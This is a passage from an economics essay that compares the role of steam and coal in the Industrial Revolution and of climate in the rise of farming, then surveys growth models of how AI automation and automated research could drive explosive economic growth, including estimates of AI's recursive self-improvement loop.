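| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The table gives percentage points of annual growth in output per worker. British output per worker grew by about 0.4% a year in 1780–1831 and 1.2% in 1831–73, according to *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts, 2003). Steam therefore accounted for perhaps a twentieth of the growth in the classic Industrial Revolution, and for nearly a third when its contribution peaked two generations later.

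Steam power spread slowly because it was expensive. It cost a Lancashire mill as much per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800, and water was cheaper for most users. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. Early engines also wasted fuel. A pre-Watt engine burned 30 pounds of coal for work that took a Watt engine 12.5 pounds and a mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine 5. Textile mills could not use high-pressure engines economically until boilers improved in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms had barely begun to use it.

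These accounts leave out spillovers, meaning gains that steam made possible in other industries without anyone paying for them. Spillovers were probably small before 1850, because inventors had designed the famous textile machines for other sources of power and canals had already let Manchester and Birmingham grow into large cities. They may have mattered much more after 1850, when better engines made large factories practical and steamships cut the cost of trade. Nobody has a good estimate of their size. Counting them would raise the estimate of steam's contribution, but mostly after 1850, when it was already highest.

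Crafts concluded that an account of nineteenth-century British growth based mainly on steam is "surely misconceived". On his figures, though, new technology as a whole was the main source of growth in output per worker, with many inventions contributing. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) estimates that six modernised industries (cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways) contributed 0.46 of the 0.78 percentage points by which output per worker grew each year between 1780 and 1860. Adding total factor productivity growth in the rest of the economy raises technology's contribution to 0.68 points.

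### Fogel's America without railways

Crafts's figures measure the growth that came through steam engines and railways. He warned that they don't show how much slower growth would have been without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else, perhaps more water wheels and canals. The difference depends on how much growth those investments would have produced.

If the money invested in steam would have earned just as much elsewhere, then without steam the economy would have lost only the social saving, which was 0.20% a year in 1850–70. If nobody would have made those investments at all, the economy would also have lost the capital, for a total of 0.38% a year. Crafts suspected that most economists would choose an assumption between these two.

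The economist Robert Fogel had made the first assumption in his 1964 study of American railways. Most historians at the time thought the railways indispensable to American growth. Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 without them and asked how much more it would have cost to move the same goods by water:

social saving = (price by water − price by rail) × quantity carried by rail

Fogel estimated that railways' saving on freight was no more than 4.7% of national output, and concluded that no single innovation was vital to economic growth in the nineteenth century. If he was right, railways brought American prosperity forward by only about fifteen months, which is how long an economy growing at 4% a year takes to make up a loss of that size.

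The water price in the formula is hypothetical. Fogel had to decide which canals Americans would have dug if they had never built railways, and what those canals would have charged when carrying all the railways' freight. He also had to assume that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price, which overstates the saving from railways. Suppose railways carry 100 tons at $1 a ton and canals would charge $1.50. The formula gives a saving of $50. But if shippers would have sent only 60 tons by canal, railways save them $30 on those tons. Sending the other 40 tons was worth between $1 and $1.50 a ton to them, so they gain an average of about 25 cents a ton, or $10, by sending those by rail. The true saving is then $40.

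Other assumptions make the loss look too small. A saving in transport costs equals the gain in national income only if the rest of the economy is perfectly competitive, with every worker and machine already in its best use. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated in 2016 that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that more canals would have done little to help. Even so, the annual loss came to only a few per cent of national output, not far from Fogel's figure. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later estimated a much larger loss when they studied manufacturing. They found that many places were using too little labour and capital, and that railways helped production expand there, a gain that a calculation from freight costs alone would leave out.

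Fogel's method is still the right place to start, because it requires the historian to name the alternative and estimate its cost. It works less well for a technology that removes a limit on growth. Farming makes up only about 1% of American output, but giving it up would cost Americans far more than 1%. Coal may have been closer to farming in this respect than to railways.

### Coal and the shortage of land

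In an economy where food, fuel, clothing and transport all come from the soil, a growing population leaves less land for each worker, and wages fall. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used this relationship to work out when English productivity started to grow. The simplest version of their model is

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log number of workers

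where α measures how quickly wages fall as workers crowd onto a fixed amount of land. The Black Death of 1348 provided a way to estimate it. Plague killed a large part of the population, wages rose, and comparing the two changes gives an α of 0.7, so that 10% fewer workers meant wages about 7% higher. With α in hand, any rise in wages that the population figures cannot explain must come from productivity.

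England's population halved between 1300 and 1450 and then recovered. Wages rose and then fell, and in 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Over the rest of the seventeenth century, they rose together, which had not happened before. In the preferred estimates of Bouscasse and his co-authors, productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They kept 1600 as the starting date in the 2025 journal version, but the date is uncertain. In their simple model, the chance that growth began before 1640 is only 60%. In an earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Clark himself found the swings in the series hard to explain.

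If the 1600 date is roughly right, steam did not start English productivity growth, which began more than a century before Watt patented his steam engine. But that growth was slow, at 2% a decade or about 0.2% a year, and steam or coal could still be why it continued and sped up.

The best evidence that England's economy became less dependent on land comes from rents. The country's population and capital stock grew enormously after 1760. If production had needed land as much as before, landlords should have been able to charge far more for it, but rents rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before the Industrial Revolution, but by only 0.29% in 1860. With this decline included in the model, productivity has to grow by only 5% a decade after 1800 to explain why wages held up, compared with 16% if the importance of land is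 held constant.

The model also shows why falling dependence on land would matter so much for continued growth. As in Kremer's model, higher wages lead to more people, who push wages back down. Wages settle at the level where this pressure balances the growth of productivity:

long-run log wage = constant + productivity growth / (α × γ)

α again measures the importance of land, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With the pre-industrial α, productivity growth of 6% a decade eventually raises wages fourfold at most. With the α of 1860, the same growth raises them nineteenfold. Ancient Greece, Song China and the Dutch Republic all had long periods of rising prosperity that eventually ended. These results suggest that England's could have ended too, even if inventors had kept working, had land stayed as scarce.

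Bouscasse and his co-authors attribute the declining importance of land mainly to coal. In 1560, people, draught animals and firewood supplied almost nine-tenths of the energy used in England and Wales, and all three need land for food, fodder or trees. Between 1700 and 1850, energy use rose more than tenfold, with coal supplying about 96% of the increase. But their model does not include coal or steam engines. It shows only that land became less important, and imports grown on other countries' land could have had a similar effect on English rents.

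Coal and steam are also separate candidate causes, although historians often discuss them together. In 1800 coal already supplied nearly four-fifths of the energy used in England and Wales, but steam engines supplied only a fifth of Britain's mechanical power, so most of that coal must have gone into household fires, kilns and furnaces. The argument from land is therefore much stronger for coal than for Watt's engine, at least until about 1830.

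### Could Britain have done without coal?

The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that coal was necessary for the Industrial Revolution but not sufficient to cause it. He calculated that replacing the coal England mined in 1800 with firewood would have taken 11 million acres of woodland, a third of the country. By the 1820s, replacing British coal output would have taken a forest covering the whole island. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, contrast these figures with the work of several economic historians who think coal was easier to replace.

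Gregory Clark and David Jacks, for instance, imagined a Europe without coal in which Britain imported timber from the Baltic. They put the extra cost at no more than 4% of British output, even in the 1860s. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* describes the findings as speculative, and Clark and Jacks accepted that by then Baltic forests would have come under strain. This is a serious problem for the estimate, which multiplies a price by a quantity, as Fogel's did. The price could have risen a great deal if Britain had tried to buy that much wood every year. Their better argument is that the textile revolution was well under way by the 1820s and 1830s, before fuel would have become a serious constraint.

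The economic historian Joel Mokyr doubts that coal was essential even to where industry developed. Ireland had to import coal from Britain and paid two to two and a half times the British price. But outside metalworking, fuel made up at most 4% of costs, so expensive coal raised Irish costs by no more than about 10%. Low Irish wages should have more than made up for that. Mokyr thinks the scarcity of a resource affects the direction of invention but does not cause it, so without coal, inventors would have put the same ingenuity into replacing it.

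Fernihough and O'Rourke tested these claims on about 2,100 European cities. Output figures for individual cities do not exist, so they used population from 1300 to 1900 and measured each city's distance from the nearest coalfield. If new uses of coal mattered, distance should have begun to affect population only once those uses spread. They looked for this change using difference-in-differences, a method that removes the effect of anything that always made one city bigger than another. Their controls also remove whatever affected a whole country in a given period.

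People may have looked hardest for coal near cities that were already growing. To deal with this problem, Fernihough and O'Rourke used the location of rock from the Carboniferous period, some 300 million years ago, which often contains coal. A city's growth could not have affected the age of the rock. They still found that being near coal made no difference to a city's growth before the Industrial Revolution and a large difference afterwards. They calculated that the new coal technologies account for about 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900.

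This is strong evidence that coal determined where cities grew, but weaker evidence about how much Europe grew in total, because the method only compares cities with each other. If a mill opened in a coal town instead of a hundred miles away, the coal town grew and the other place did not, but Europe gained only the saving on fuel. Some of the 60% is probably this kind of relocation, and city population is an imperfect measure of output. In the abstract of the version published in 2021, Fernihough and O'Rourke report the change after 1750 but not the 60%.

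The two calculations conflict less than they appear to, because they treat substitutes for coal differently. Clark and Jacks assume that Britain would have found another fuel and grown in much the same way. The 60% comes from comparing places with and without cheap coal at a time when nobody had a good substitute. If an affordable substitute was available, Clark and Jacks are closer to being right. On balance, the rent evidence favours a large role for coal after about 1800, since it reflects the whole economy and does not depend on comparing one city with another.

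### Wages, ideas and institutions

Robert Allen's explanation is based on prices. British workers in the eighteenth century were expensive by international standards and British coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour and burned coal could pay for itself in Britain when it would have lost money elsewhere. That would explain why inventors developed the spinning jenny, the coke furnace and the steam engine there. As the machines became more efficient, they became profitable in places with cheaper workers or more expensive coal, and so they spread. Steam power had reached the coalfields of Belgium, northern France and western Germany by the middle of the nineteenth century, which fits this explanation well.

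Allen's theory requires that British wages were already high before the machines arrived, so something else must have raised them. Bouscasse and his co-authors suggest that seventeenth-century productivity growth did. If so, Allen explains why growth turned towards coal and machinery, but not why it began. Mokyr's objection about coal also applies here. Inventors can learn from prices which problems are worth solving, but workers have been expensive at other times and places and no industrial revolution followed.

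Mokyr himself argues that Europeans came to believe they could improve their lives through science and reason, and built up useful knowledge on that basis. As evidence, he and the historian Deirdre McCloskey stress that the improvements went well beyond cotton, iron and steam. A shortage of one resource would not explain so many kinds of invention, but a change in how people thought about invention might. Some statistical evidence also suggests that knowledge mattered. Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities that adopted the printing press in the fifteenth century grew 60% faster in the sixteenth than those that did not. Literacy in England rose over the same period, and the price of books fell sharply.

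It is hard to say when a culture of progress began, so almost any date for the start of growth can be made to fit this explanation. Crafts's figures partly support it. Technology explains most of the growth in output per worker, as Mokyr would expect, but more than half of that growth came from six industries, which leaves less improvement in the rest of the economy than McCloskey's description suggests.

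Explanations based on institutions make firmer predictions about dates. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that growth became possible after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained enough power over the Crown to make property secure. But productivity in England had already risen by about a third between 1600 and 1680, and its growth did not speed up much afterwards. In the simple model of Bouscasse and his co-authors, productivity grew by 4.2% a decade from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% a decade from 1680 to 1810. The revolution is therefore very unlikely to have started this growth, though it may have protected it.

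Other institutional explanations fit the new dates better. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade made merchants rich, and that the merchants then fought for secure property rights. In their account, economic growth came before the political change, as those dates require. Allen earlier pointed to the slow rise of the yeomen, farmers who had gained enough of a stake in their land by the sixteenth century to profit from improving it. Henry VIII's sale of monastery lands, the growth of London and the arrival of skilled refugees also happened at about the right time. An accurate date for the start of growth can therefore rule out later causes, but it isn't enough to identify which of the many candidates around 1600 mattered.

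These explanations mostly concern different stages. Printing and trade could have started growth, high wages and cheap coal could have directed it towards machines, and coal could have kept a shortage of land from stopping it. Each may be what Mackie called an INUS condition, a factor that is not enough on its own but is a necessary part of a combination that is enough, where other combinations could also have produced the same result.

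### A takeoff without a special cause

Perhaps nothing special happened in the eighteenth century to cause the Industrial Revolution. The economist Roger Koppl, with Abigail Devereaux, Jim Herriot and Stuart Kauffman, proposed this in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018). In their model, people make new things by modifying or combining the things they already have, and a few of the results turn out to be useful. This same process, going on since the Stone Age, produces very slow change for an extremely long time and then, inevitably, a sudden takeoff.

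The takeoff comes from the number of possible combinations. Ten objects can form 45 pairs, while a hundred objects can form 4,950. Suppose, with invented numbers and counting only pairs, that a society starts with ten inventions and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of producing another. The society then takes about a thousand years to reach 20 inventions. It reaches 200 some 900 years after that, and 2,000 after a further 90. A historian of this society would probably look for a cause in the last century, but the rule never changed. (Counting only pairs produces the same kind of accelerating curve that Roodman fitted to world output. Larger combinations make the takeoff more abrupt.)

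In such a world, removing one invention makes little difference. Removing one of the 20 inventions in the year 1000 delays the takeoff by about fifty years, while removing one of the 200 in 1900 delays it by about six months. Fogel reached the same conclusion about railways by a different method, and it would apply to the steam engine too.

But the model reaches this result by treating all inventions alike. Anyone who thinks coal removed a limit on growth will say that some inventions matter far more than others, and the model gives no reason to think otherwise. It also does not explain why the takeoff happened in Britain, and the modeller can get a takeoff at almost any date by changing the assumed chance of success. The model does show that growth can accelerate suddenly without a sudden cause. Evidence like that from rents and coalfields is needed to judge whether the Industrial Revolution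 had a sudden cause.

### Farming after the Ice Age

The farming transition has a better candidate for an outside cause. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age. Ice and ocean cores show that the climate was dry and could change drastically and quickly, so a community that depended on a few crops would have faced repeated disaster. The air also contained less carbon dioxide, which made plants grow more slowly. Then, a little over eleven thousand years ago, the climate became warmer and much steadier.

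The strongest evidence for their view is that people took up farming independently in several parts of the world after this change and, as far as anyone knows, nowhere before it. People in the Near East, China and the Americas started within a few thousand years of each other, after tens of thousands of years in which nobody farmed. That timing would be a remarkable coincidence if farming had depended on one brilliant invention. A change in climate is a better explanation because it affected all of them.

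Climate alone was not enough, however. An earlier warm period, around 125,000 years ago, produced no farming, and after the last ice age some regions started thousands of years later than others. Richerson and his co-authors attributed these differences to how quickly people developed the necessary tools and ways of organising themselves. They thought farming would eventually have spread nearly everywhere once the climate allowed it. If so, no particular group of early farmers caused the transition, because others would have taken their place. Its cause was the steadier climate, without which farming was impossible.

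In 2011, the economist Samuel Bowles tested whether people took up farming because it was a better way to get food. He estimated how many calories foragers and farmers using hand tools produced per hour of work, allowing for storage, processing, delay and the risk of relying on a few crops. The estimates are rough, since they rely partly on much later societies, but they do not support the idea that the first cereal farmers were more productive than foragers. Bowles suggested that farming spread because farming societies had more children and could defeat their neighbours in war.

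Farming supports many more people on the same land, so it could raise world output without raising output per hour. A growth accountant studying an early farming village would have found no gain in output per hour and could easily have concluded that farming was unimportant.

### What the two transitions suggest about AI

The order of events is a poor guide to whether AI causes the next growth transition. English productivity began to rise more than a century before Watt's engine, but the engine and the coal it burned may still be why growth reached industrial rates and stayed there. Similarly, world growth might start to rise in the 2030s because of cheap energy or better institutions, then reach 30% a year only because AI replaces scarce workers. AI would then be a cause of the transition even though it didn't start the acceleration, because without it growth would have levelled off well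 below the new rate.

A technology's small measured contribution in its early decades is weak evidence for or against a large effect later. A growth accountant in 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, would have credited steam with 0.02% a year. Steam had its largest effect about eighty years after the patent. Electricity in America took about forty years from the first commercial power stations, and computers took less time still. AI may well be faster again, but a forecaster should not rely heavily on the comparison with steam, because many technologies that contribute little at first never contribute much, and people don't remember those as general-purpose technologies.

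It would be more informative to know whether AI is removing the main limit on growth. Before 1800 that limit was land. Today it is probably labour, as Hanson argued. Coal seems to have made production less dependent on land. In England that dependence fell by almost half between 1760 and 1860, a change that is clearer in rents than in the growth accounts for steam. If AI is having the same effect on labour, production should depend less and less on the number of workers. The analogy is imperfect because land was useful mainly for growing things, while people do an enormous variety of jobs. AI would have to replace labour in most of those jobs, including the physical ones, before labour stopped holding growth back.

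History gives less support to the idea that AI would be the only cause, since neither past transition has an accepted single cause. Even the best case for coal as the cause of the Industrial Revolution doesn't explain the growth of the seventeenth century, and the best case for climate as the cause of farming still requires people who were able to farm. After two hundred years of study, economic historians' estimates of what coal contributed to the Industrial Revolution still range from almost nothing to more than half of city growth. A forecaster who is 95% sure that AI will be the only cause of the next transition, if there is one, therefore needs reasons other than historical precedent. A high probability that AI will be one of several necessary causes is easier to defend.

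## How economic models connect AI to faster growth

If labour limits growth today, replacing workers with machines could speed it up. Economists have studied two ways this could happen. AI systems and robots could do the work people now do, so the economy could add labour by building machines instead of waiting for the population to grow. AI systems could also do research, so a richer economy could pay for more research and become richer still. In the models, either route leads to a growth transition under precise conditions, and most of the disagreement is about whether those conditions would hold.

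### Machines that do the work

Building more machines has limited value today because someone has to operate them. In a standard model,

output = technology × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

where α is capital's share of income, about a third. Doubling capital with the same workforce then raises output by only 26%. Each machine produces about a third less than before but wears out just as fast, so in the end saving pays only for replacements. Lasting growth in output per worker has to come from better technology.

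Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do. Doubling the machines doubles output, so output is proportional to capital:

output = v × capital

Here v is the yearly output of one unit of capital. If people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, capital grows by s × v × capital and shrinks by δ × capital. Dividing by capital gives

growth rate = s × v − δ

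With s = 0.3, v = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, growth is 10% a year, about three times the present rate, even with no further improvement in technology.

Explosive growth of 30% a year requires much more. With the same machines, people would have to save 70% of output. If they still saved 30%, v would have to be about 1.17, which means the economy would produce more than the value of its entire capital stock every year. If v were 0.25 at that same saving rate, growth would be 2.5%, slower than today. Replacing all human labour is therefore not quite enough for a transition, because the machines must also produce enough relative to their cost.

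*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) interprets v as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If technology keeps improving, v rises and growth speeds up. Suppose v starts at 0.5 and rises by 2% a year. Including the rise in v, growth starts at 12% and reaches 27% after 35 years, when v has doubled. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) calls this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a definite date, as in Roodman's fitted curve.

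Machines that can do every job might exist for decades before anyone builds many of them. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, robots become worth building when

capital per worker > cost of a robot worker × α/(1 − α)

Suppose a robot that can replace any worker costs $1 million. If capital's share of income, α, is a third, firms start building robots once capital per worker passes $500,000. If capital per worker is $250,000 now and grows by 2% a year, reaching that level takes 35 years. If the price of robots also falls by 10% a year, firms start building them in less than six years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rising wages would eventually make such machines profitable even without a sudden advance in AI, as long as they can be built at some price.

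Land and raw materials could slow this process. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these inputs below 5% and show that, at a 5% share, long-run growth equals technology growth divided by 0.05. Technology growth of 1% a year would then support output growth of 20% a year. But an economy with the numbers above would start at about 10.5% and take well over a century to get close to 20%, so the long-run figure is of little use for predicting growth in the first few decades.

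Physical limits on energy would not prevent growth of 10% or 30% a year from starting, but they would end it fairly soon by historical standards. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 90 years of 10% growth, or just over 30 years of 30% growth.

### Machines that do research

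Economists often model the growth of technology as

growth rate of technology ∝ researchers^λ / technology^β

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below one if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. For growth to stay constant, the two effects have to cancel, which makes long-run technology growth equal to λ/β times the growth in the number of researchers. We can call λ/β the return to research. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated it at about 1/3, so the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%.

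AI that could do research would add researchers much faster than that. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, and five more years at that pace would multiply it 64-fold.

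Even so, a single jump in research effort would not produce lasting fast growth. With a return of 1/3, a permanent 64-fold increase would eventually make technology four times (the cube root of 64) as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Growth would be fastest at first. If technology had been growing by 1% a year before the jump, then with λ = 1 and β = 3 it would double in under four years and take almost thirty more to double again. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the return is the same, but the first doubling would take about fifteen years.

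For fast growth to last, the gains from research have to pay for still more research. Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises, people save part of the increase, and once capital has caught up, both output and capital are higher by 1/(1 − α)%. If machines do a fraction m of research, the extra capital increases research effort and speeds up technology by mλ/(1 − α)%. Ideas have also become harder to find, which slows technology by β%. The loop accelerates if the first effect is larger:

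mλ/(1 − α) > β

This is Trammell and Korinek's condition in slightly different notation, and it rearranges to

α + m × (λ/β) > 1

In this model, α and m can be read as the fractions of production and research done by machines. With today's α of a third and fully automated research (m = 1), a return of 1/3 gives a total of only 2/3. If λ = 1, a 1% improvement in technology would then increase research by 1.5% but make ideas 3% harder to find. If machines did three-quarters of production instead, the same improvement would increase research by 4%, so growth would accelerate.

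| Estimate of the return to research | Return | Production that machines must do if they do all research | Share of both if production and research automate equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (Bloom and co-authors) | 1/3 | 67% | 75% |
| Adjusted for falling average ability of researchers | 3/5 | 40% | 63% |
| AI software | at least 1 | today's third is enough | 50% or less |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | today's third is enough | 17% |

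The returns are estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite, and the last two columns follow from the condition. The software and semiconductor rows would apply to the whole economy only if technology in general improved as easily as those two products have.

Aghion and colleagues had already shown that growth could become explosive with only half of production and half of research automated. Their example assumes that ideas become harder to find quite slowly. With the return of 1/3 from Bloom and co-authors, the same half-automated economy has a total of 0.67 and does not accelerate. (Charles Jones has since marked one step of the published proof as wrong, and Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.)

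Once the condition is met, how soon growth takes off depends on how far it is exceeded and how fast technology is already growing. If mλ/(1 − α) exceeds β by d, and technology is growing at rate g, the model reaches infinite output in 1/(d × g) years. With d = 1, that is 100 years if technology is growing at 1% a year, or 20 years if a burst of automated research has already raised its growth to 5%.

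Davidson's report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), used models of this kind to argue that AI could bring explosive growth this century. Such growth generally requires increasing returns to accumulable inputs, which means that doubling everything the economy can accumulate, including technology, more than doubles output. The economy in Kremer's model met this requirement because population grew with output, and AI could allow the economy to meet it again.

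Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek have since extended the theory to several technologies that improve each other, such as chips and software. Suppose a 1% improvement in either speeds up its own progress by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. Neither could keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, the progress of each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. (Mathematically, growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects exceeds 1.) An analyst who studied software and chips separately could find diminishing returns in both and miss the acceleration they produce together.

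### Weak links

All of the half-automated examples assume that plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. Charles Jones argues against this assumption in much of his recent work. He compares production to a chain with weak links, in which every task is essential. If the output of one task is limited, total output stays finite even when the output of all the others is unlimited.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below one when inputs cannot easily replace each other. Suppose it is 0.5, and people originally do every task. If machines then take over a fraction b of the tasks,

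output = 1 / (b/x + (1 − b)/y)

where x is output of the automated tasks and y is output of the others, both relative to the start. Let machines do 90% of tasks ten times as fast while people do the rest as before. Total output rises 5.3-fold. Making the machines infinitely fast only brings it to 10-fold.

Displaced workers can also move to the tasks that machines can't do. If machines do 90% of tasks, each remaining task can have ten times as many workers, and the limit rises from 10-fold to 100-fold.

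| Tasks that machines do, infinitely fast | Limit on output if workers stay in their old tasks | Limit if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Even with weak links, growth can be very fast for a while. If output rises a hundredfold, it grows 26% a year when the rise takes twenty years, but less than 5% a year when it takes a century. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as where it stops. But the table shows the most favourable case, in which machine output is unlimited and workers can do any remaining job equally well.

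The history of computing shows why Jones takes the problem seriously. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become roughly a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up. Power plants, by contrast, have improved only modestly, and physics limits their efficiency. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an infinite supply of something that takes 2% of spending would raise output by only about 2%.

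Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how these forces worked in the past. When a firm first replaces a worker with a machine, it gains almost nothing, because it switches at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at the same tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This supports treating automation as a cause of growth, though the estimate depends on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year.

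They then projected the model forward, with automation leading to more ideas and more ideas to further automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060. The paper is marked as preliminary, but its projections show how much depends on the assumed pace of automation. Even in the faster case, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the largest gains.

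*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to this assumption. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts much of Jones's analysis but expects automation to come sooner. It puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 and predicts at least 30% instead. The two views differ less than they seem to, because even 13% is several times the present rate and would meet the definition of a growth transition if it lasted.

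Trammell and Korinek have a more general answer to weak links. People may keep inventing new tasks, but they have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and machines with all of those abilities could do the new tasks too. This seems right about what machines could do. But customers may still insist on a person for childcare, religious services, sport or the arts, and spending could shift towards these as everything else becomes cheap. Regulations that require a human signature would have the same effect on output as a task that no machine can do.

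### Whether AI would also run out of ideas

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that AI would improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed human intelligence. He argues that each improvement tends to be harder than the last. Chip makers, for example, now need many times as many researchers to double the density of transistors on a chip as they did in the 1970s. He also argues that slow steps would delay fast ones, and that enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

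The chip industry is also one of the best examples for the opposite view. Trammell and Korinek point out that chips have improved about five times as fast as the number of researchers working on them has grown. At that ratio, each doubling in chip efficiency requires only 15% more research effort to keep progress steady. If chips were the researchers, doubling their efficiency would double the research effort, far more than the 15% needed. In the economy as a whole, technology has improved only about a third as fast as research effort has grown, so each doubling of technology requires eight times the effort. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but whether this stops the loop depends on how quickly they get harder to find.

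The high returns in the last two rows of the earlier table may be overstated. Chip makers benefited from discoveries in other industries, and AI researchers had rapidly growing computing power for their experiments, so some of the progress credited to researchers should probably be credited to those inputs.

AI might also search for ideas differently from people. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why research gets harder. The first is that people must spend longer learning what others have found, a problem that an AI able to absorb far more might avoid. The second is that the easiest discoveries may already be gone. They compare research to fishing, where AI may help the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". Trammell and Korinek add that firms could run many copies of their best AI researcher, whereas expanding a human research workforce means hiring people of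 lower average ability. The 3/5 in the earlier table is an estimate of the return after correcting for this decline in average ability.

Two other arguments apply even if ideas remain plentiful. Some experiments have to follow one another, so research may have a maximum speed, however many AI systems work on it. Investors may also stop funding inventions if a better one always arrives before they can make a profit. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, machines do the first step of an invention and people do the second. Faster machines shorten the time during which an inventor can earn a profit, so people do less research, and growth can fall.

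Thorstad's arguments count mainly against the research loop and growth rates that keep rising. They are only a weak objection to growth from machines doing ordinary work. An AI no cleverer than a capable person could still run a factory or a warehouse, and the example of 10% growth assumes no new ideas.

### Waiting for factories

The formula s × v − δ assumes that investment turns into working machines immediately. In practice, companies take years to build power stations and chip factories. If every machine takes τ years to build, the machines that start work today were paid for by the smaller economy of τ years ago, so

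growth rate = s × v × e^(−τ × growth rate) − δ

Growth now appears on both sides of the equation, so delays reduce growth more when it is faster. A two-year wait lowers growth from 10% to about 8%, from 30% to 19%, and from 100% to 41%. Construction times would therefore do little to stop a transition to 10% growth, but they make it much harder for output to double every few months. AI might shorten the wait by designing factories better or running building sites around the clock, but some steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, would still take time.

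Information can also take time to accumulate. Trammell and Korinek suggest that improvements may depend on experience from production, which research alone can't provide. A million virtual engineers could design a new battery in an afternoon and still need several years of data on how it ages. Research would then speed up only about as fast as the rest of the economy, and available computing power would be a poor guide to how fast technology could advance.

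### How strong the loop in AI research is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller loop inside AI development. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Progress has been so fast that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. The paper examines whether this progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

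It could if a 1% improvement in algorithms made the next improvements arrive more than 1% faster. The total has two parts:

direct effect of better algorithms on further progress + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

If the total is below one, growth slows with each round of improvement and the acceleration gradually ends. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee a total above one, because automated researchers could still face diminishing returns.

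Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point gain in AI capability raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI has helped engineers. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening.

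In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill describe the calibration behind this estimate as very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Their conclusion also leaves out AI companies' use of revenue to buy more chips, which can keep progress accelerating even while the loop between algorithms and capability is too weak to sustain itself.

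An acceleration could also end early. Suppose training a model has two stages, each taking half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect AI to produce them because it will help more with some parts of research than with others. AI can at most double the speed of code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for instance.

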